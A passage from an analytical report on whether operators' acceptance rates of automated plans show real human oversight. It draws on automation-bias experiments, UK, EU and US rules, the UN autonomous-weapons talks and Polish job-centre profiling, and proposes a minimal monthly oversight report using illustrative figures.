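| Looked without taking it in | All of those needed | A wrong value or relationship | 4 |
| Knowingly discounted the evidence | All of those needed | The contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four people who had looked at the contradictory information without registering it said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. The one person who remembered the contradiction gave no clear reason for ignoring it.

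From a viewing log alone, five of these 11 people would have looked like thorough reviewers. The log would have shown that the other six stopped early, but not whether they felt hurried or thought they had seen enough. Eye tracking has the same limitation. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight-management system's mode and still misjudged the mode.

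Different log measures can also support opposite conclusions. *Check the box!* reports an experiment with a hiring tool in which one group learned that the system could make errors. At one level of the display, this group spent less time on the main pages than the control group (an average of 121 seconds against 234), but it clicked more often (33 times against 28) and spent longer on the detailed pages (74 seconds against 48). The warned group would look careless if judged by time on the main pages, while its clicks and time on the detailed pages suggest the reverse. The spread within each group was wide, so these averages are a poor guide to any one person's behaviour.

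A planning tool could add recall questions to its log. Just after an approval, it might hide the plan and ask how much fuel aircraft 4 will have left. An operator who opened the fuel display but answers wrongly probably looked at it without taking it in. The questions would have to be rare, because operators who expect them will read the displays just to answer them. The questions would also misjudge some people, since four of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

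The second experiment also points to a problem with seeded faults. Of the 44 participants who had never seen the aid fail, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once, at the start. An operator who learns of a first seeded fault may therefore treat the next 28 differently. That would be useful as training, but the test would then measure how an operator behaves after recently seeing the planner fail, rather than after months of seeing it work.

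### When a deadline makes bias worse

Bias and lack of time can also act together. In the pathology experiment, a deadline did not make experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they switched under a deadline, their answers were further from the truth (by about 28 percentage points on average, against 19 without a deadline). They also moved closer to the AI's advice (0.65 against 0.58 on a scale where 1 means adopting it completely). These differences are suggestive at best, because there were only 38 such switches.

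*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related paper on AI advice in pathology, found that the closeness of the AI's advice to the pathologists' earlier estimates mattered less when time was short. The paper suggests that hurried pathologists may accept the AI's figure whether or not it fits their own judgement. If so, lack of time is a cause of automation bias, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains a particular approval.

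An experiment can still measure how much bias and lack of time each contribute to acceptance if it varies the deadline and the quality of the recommended plan separately. On each trial, the operator sees two plans, one sound and one flawed, and the software recommends one of them. The operator has either 30 or 180 seconds to choose. The invented figures below show how often operators would accept the recommended plan under each explanation.

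| Explanation | Sound plan, 30 seconds | Sound plan, 180 seconds | Flawed plan, 30 seconds | Flawed plan, 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective checking | 97% | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Automation bias | 98% | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Lack of time | 98% | 97% | 70% | 10% |
| Both bias and lack of time | 98% | 97% | 70% | 40% |

At 30 seconds, the last three rows are identical, so no experiment with a single short deadline could distinguish them. The sound plans are also needed because, if more time lowered acceptance of both kinds of plan equally, operators would be rejecting more without judging any better.

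In the last row, operators still accept 40% of flawed plans when they have plenty of time. Some of these faults may be hard to see. Checking this requires extra trials that show the same pairs of plans without a recommendation. Suppose operators in these trials choose the flawed plan 30% of the time when given 30 seconds and 10% when given 180. The recommendation then adds 40 percentage points at the short deadline (70 − 30) and 30 at the long one (40 − 10). The increase at the long deadline is the clearer sign of bias, because the increase at the short one may include some sensible guesses. An operator with no time to compare two plans has good reason to take the recommended one.

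In this example, the deadline increases the effect of the recommendation by ten points, as we would expect if pressure makes bias worse. But an effect of that size is hard to detect. Researchers need about 42 decisions on flawed recommendations at each deadline to have an 80% chance of finding the drop from 70% to 40%. For the same chance of finding the ten-point increase, they need about 590 decisions in each of the four conditions (two deadlines, with and without a recommendation), or nearly 2,400 in all. Both figures assume that the decisions are independent, which is doubtful when one person makes many of them.

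The researchers also have to decide how often the software should recommend the flawed plan. If it does so in half of the trials, collecting 84 decisions on flawed recommendations takes only 168 trials, but participants will soon stop trusting the software. At a rate of 5%, which a fairly good planner might have, collecting the same 84 decisions takes 1,680 trials. At two minutes each, that is 56 hours of work, which 14 operators could do in half a day.

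## Whether acceptance rates should be used to judge oversight

Few auditors can ask 14 operators for half a day of testing, but the acceptance rate is already in the log. Anyone who has to judge how well people control a planning tool will therefore be tempted to use the acceptance rate. Most existing rules require human judgement without saying how to measure it.

### What the rules require

UK data protection law comes closest to using the acceptance rate. It adds safeguards when software makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, told organisations that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a decision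 isn't solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it.

In its guidance on AI, the ICO tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they really assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Both conditions must hold, so if a reviewer agrees with 99% of recommendations but can show her reasons, her decisions shouldn't count as solely automated. The guidance sets no percentage at which agreement becomes routine. A high acceptance rate is a reason to examine the reviews more closely, but evidence that reviewers assessed the output has to come from elsewhere.

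In a draft impact assessment published in May 2026, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they find it hard to apply. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the regulator's updated guidance as requiring a decision-maker with real authority, who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. A decision-maker could meet that standard for a year without overriding any output.

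Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard, override or reverse that output. The article does not mention acceptance or override rates. The Act's high-risk list includes software that dispatches emergency services, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore probably cover the flood planner, but not a version used only by an army.

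The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive sets no acceptance or override rate, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Because the standard concerns the use of force, an officer who thinks hard about whether to attack but always accepts the aircraft the software suggests could arguably meet it.

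### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures include limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. It also calls for steps to prevent automation bias "as much as possible". The draft contains no acceptance or override rate.

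The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But it objected that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to keep those requirements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The loss of traceability probably matters most for collecting acceptance data, since a duty to keep decisions traceable would have been a natural basis for logging what operators approve.

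A common measure of control would also meet opposition. Russia's delegate said at a meeting in September that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye's delegate had told the experts that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript.

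The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states did not commit to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can still recommend a binding protocol. A duty to report acceptance data therefore remains possible, though unlikely.

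Even a strict treaty might miss allocation plans. The chair of the expert group explained that the text's definition depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. The definition seems to leave out weapons that attack only a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, picked by military personnel. Suppose an officer picks a formation of ten vehicles and software decides which drone attacks which vehicle. The officer's choice might put the weapon outside the treaty, even if nobody had checked the allocation.

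### Unemployed people in Poland

Critics of a public-sector system have used a low override rate as evidence of weak oversight. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile had the fewest options. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, was among the critics who cited this figure.

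How damaging the figure is depends on how many profiles were wrong. If clerks change a share e of all results, and a share q of the results are wrong, then the share of wrong results that clerks correct is at most

e / q

With an override rate of 1%, clerks corrected at most 5% of the wrong profiles if 20% were wrong, and at most 20% if 5% were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected all of them. Knowing the override rate isn't enough to tell which of these error rates is closest to the true one. But 24 questions and three categories are unlikely to have classified 99% of people correctly, so the critics were probably right that clerks let many poor results through.

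The critics' further conclusion that clerks had no influence is weaker, because clerks asked the questions and entered the answers. A clerk who thought someone needed more help could have reworded a question or picked a different answer, and the profile would still have been recorded as unchanged. Similarly, operators in the OPS-USERS missions changed the planner's priorities and then accepted its schedule.

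The figure also didn't show why clerks left the results alone. Observers suggested that the clerks had too little time, thought the software was objective, or feared trouble with their supervisors. Fear doesn't fit any of the usual three readings of a high acceptance rate, because a clerk who sees that a profile is wrong but leaves it to avoid trouble isn't hurried, biased or trusting. The same could happen in an armed force, where a junior officer may have to justify every departure from the software's plan but never has to justify an approval.

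Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified what data the job centres collected. The override rate was not the basis for this ruling either. The government scrapped the system in 2019.

### The rate as an alarm

An acceptance rate is very easy to collect, and the same unit can track it for years. Members of Congress who hear that human approval may not amount to control could at least ask the Pentagon for the rate. They would learn little from a single figure but could learn more from how it changes over time.

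Suppose that the flood operators review 500 plans a month and usually accept 90% of them. If each decision is independent, chance alone moves the monthly rate by more than about 2.6 percentage points in only one month out of 20. A month at 97% therefore needs an explanation. Developers may have improved the planner, the floods may have been simpler, or the unit may have lost staff and the remaining operators stopped reading the plans. With only 50 plans a month, an operator who normally accepts 90% would accept at least 48 (96%) by chance about one month in nine, so a small unit would have to wait longer before drawing any conclusion.

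Decisions in real work are not independent, because one week of bad weather can affect dozens of plans. A unit would do better to base its alarm threshold on how much its own acceptance rate has varied.

A sudden fall in the acceptance rate can be just as informative, though it may reflect the planner's performance more than the operator's. In the Phoenix simulation, the controller changed far more flights when the traffic included aircraft that the software couldn't schedule reliably. An auditor who took those changes as proof of vigilance would have overlooked the software's limitation.

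Comparing operators avoids part of this problem. If the software assigns plans to operators at random and one operator accepts 99% of 300 plans while the others average 88%, plan quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor still doesn't know who is right, because the one operator may be approving plans unread or the others may be changing sound plans.

### Token edits

Using the acceptance rate as a target is riskier than using it as a warning sign, because operators can change the rate without checking the plans any better. A measure becomes less informative once people start trying to hit a target for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

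Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, of which two are flawed. The operator catches one flaw, misses the other and also edits one sound plan, so the acceptance rate is 98%. The organisation considers this too high and demands 90% or less. The easiest way to comply is to swap two neighbouring aircraft in eight more sound plans. This meets the target, but the missed flaw still gets through and the swaps can make the search worse. If one in 20 swaps creates a new fault, such as leaving an aircraft short of fuel, the average number of flawed plans that reach the aircraft rises from 1 to 1.4 per 100.

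An auditor could look for token edits by comparing each plan's score before and after the change, since a pointless swap will usually leave the score about the same. But an edit that steers an aircraft around smoke that isn't in the planner's data may also leave the score about the same, or even worsen it. Asking operators to type a reason for each change would help auditors distinguish the two, but only until operators learned which reasons auditors accept.

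Managers and suppliers can also change the acceptance rate. If a tool offers 10 obviously bad plans for every 90 good ones, an operator who rejects only the bad ones accepts 90% of plans but may not have scrutinized the hard cases at all.

Incentives to raise or lower acceptance rates differ between organisations. The ICO lets UK employers choose between meaningful human involvement, which takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, and full automation with extra safeguards. An employer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to produce some overrides. A company selling planning software would rather show that customers accept nearly every plan, and a commander who wants faster approvals might also prefer a high acceptance rate.

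An auditor should collect the acceptance rate and investigate when it shifts, but shouldn't reward or punish anyone for how high or low it is. A rule that treated, say, 95% acceptance as proof of failure would be unfair to operators with a good planner and easy for others to evade.

### The smallest useful report

Four sets of figures would make a reported rate interpretable. The table gives invented values for one month with the flood planner.

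| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened to every plan offered, and whether it needed approval | 1,000 twelve-task plans, all needing approval: 940 approved unchanged, 35 edited, 15 rejected, 10 lapsed |
| Share of ordinary plans that were flawed, from a random sample reviewed without knowledge of the operator's decision | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Sound and flawed plans accepted in tests at the normal tempo | 192 of 200 sound (96%), 12 of 40 flawed (30%) |
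| Flawed plans accepted in tests with no deadline | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The first row gives the headline rate of 94% and lets readers recalculate it using a different counting method. A plan edited shortly after approval should count as modified unless new information prompted the edit.

The next two rows show what the review achieves. If 3% of plans are flawed, 1,000 plans include about 30 flawed ones, and operators who accept 30% of those let about nine through. If tests measured that acceptance rate with only 40 seeded faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, so between 5 and 14 flawed plans could get through, even if exactly 3% of plans are flawed.

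The random sample lets an auditor check whether operators behave the same way in tests as in ordinary work. Here, the share of flawed plans in the sample and the acceptance rates in the tests give an expected overall acceptance rate of 94% (0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.30), which matches the log. An expected rate of 85% would have suggested that operators were more suspicious during the tests than usual. Without the sample, an auditor could calculate the share of flawed plans from the other figures, but only by assuming that operators behaved the same way in both settings.

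The last row shows that with no deadline, operators would let about three flawed plans through instead of nine, so slower work or more staff might stop the other six. Finding out why operators still approved the remaining three would take a separate experiment, which a monthly report can't reasonably include.

For weapons, the report should give separate counts of flaws that could lead to an unlawful killing and flaws that waste fuel or time. An armed force might refuse to publish these figures because an enemy could learn which faults its operators miss, but it could still give them in confidence to a parliamentary committee or an inspector. Türkiye's delegate insisted that the UN experts' report shouldn't require anyone to share source code or training data, and reporting these figures would require neither.
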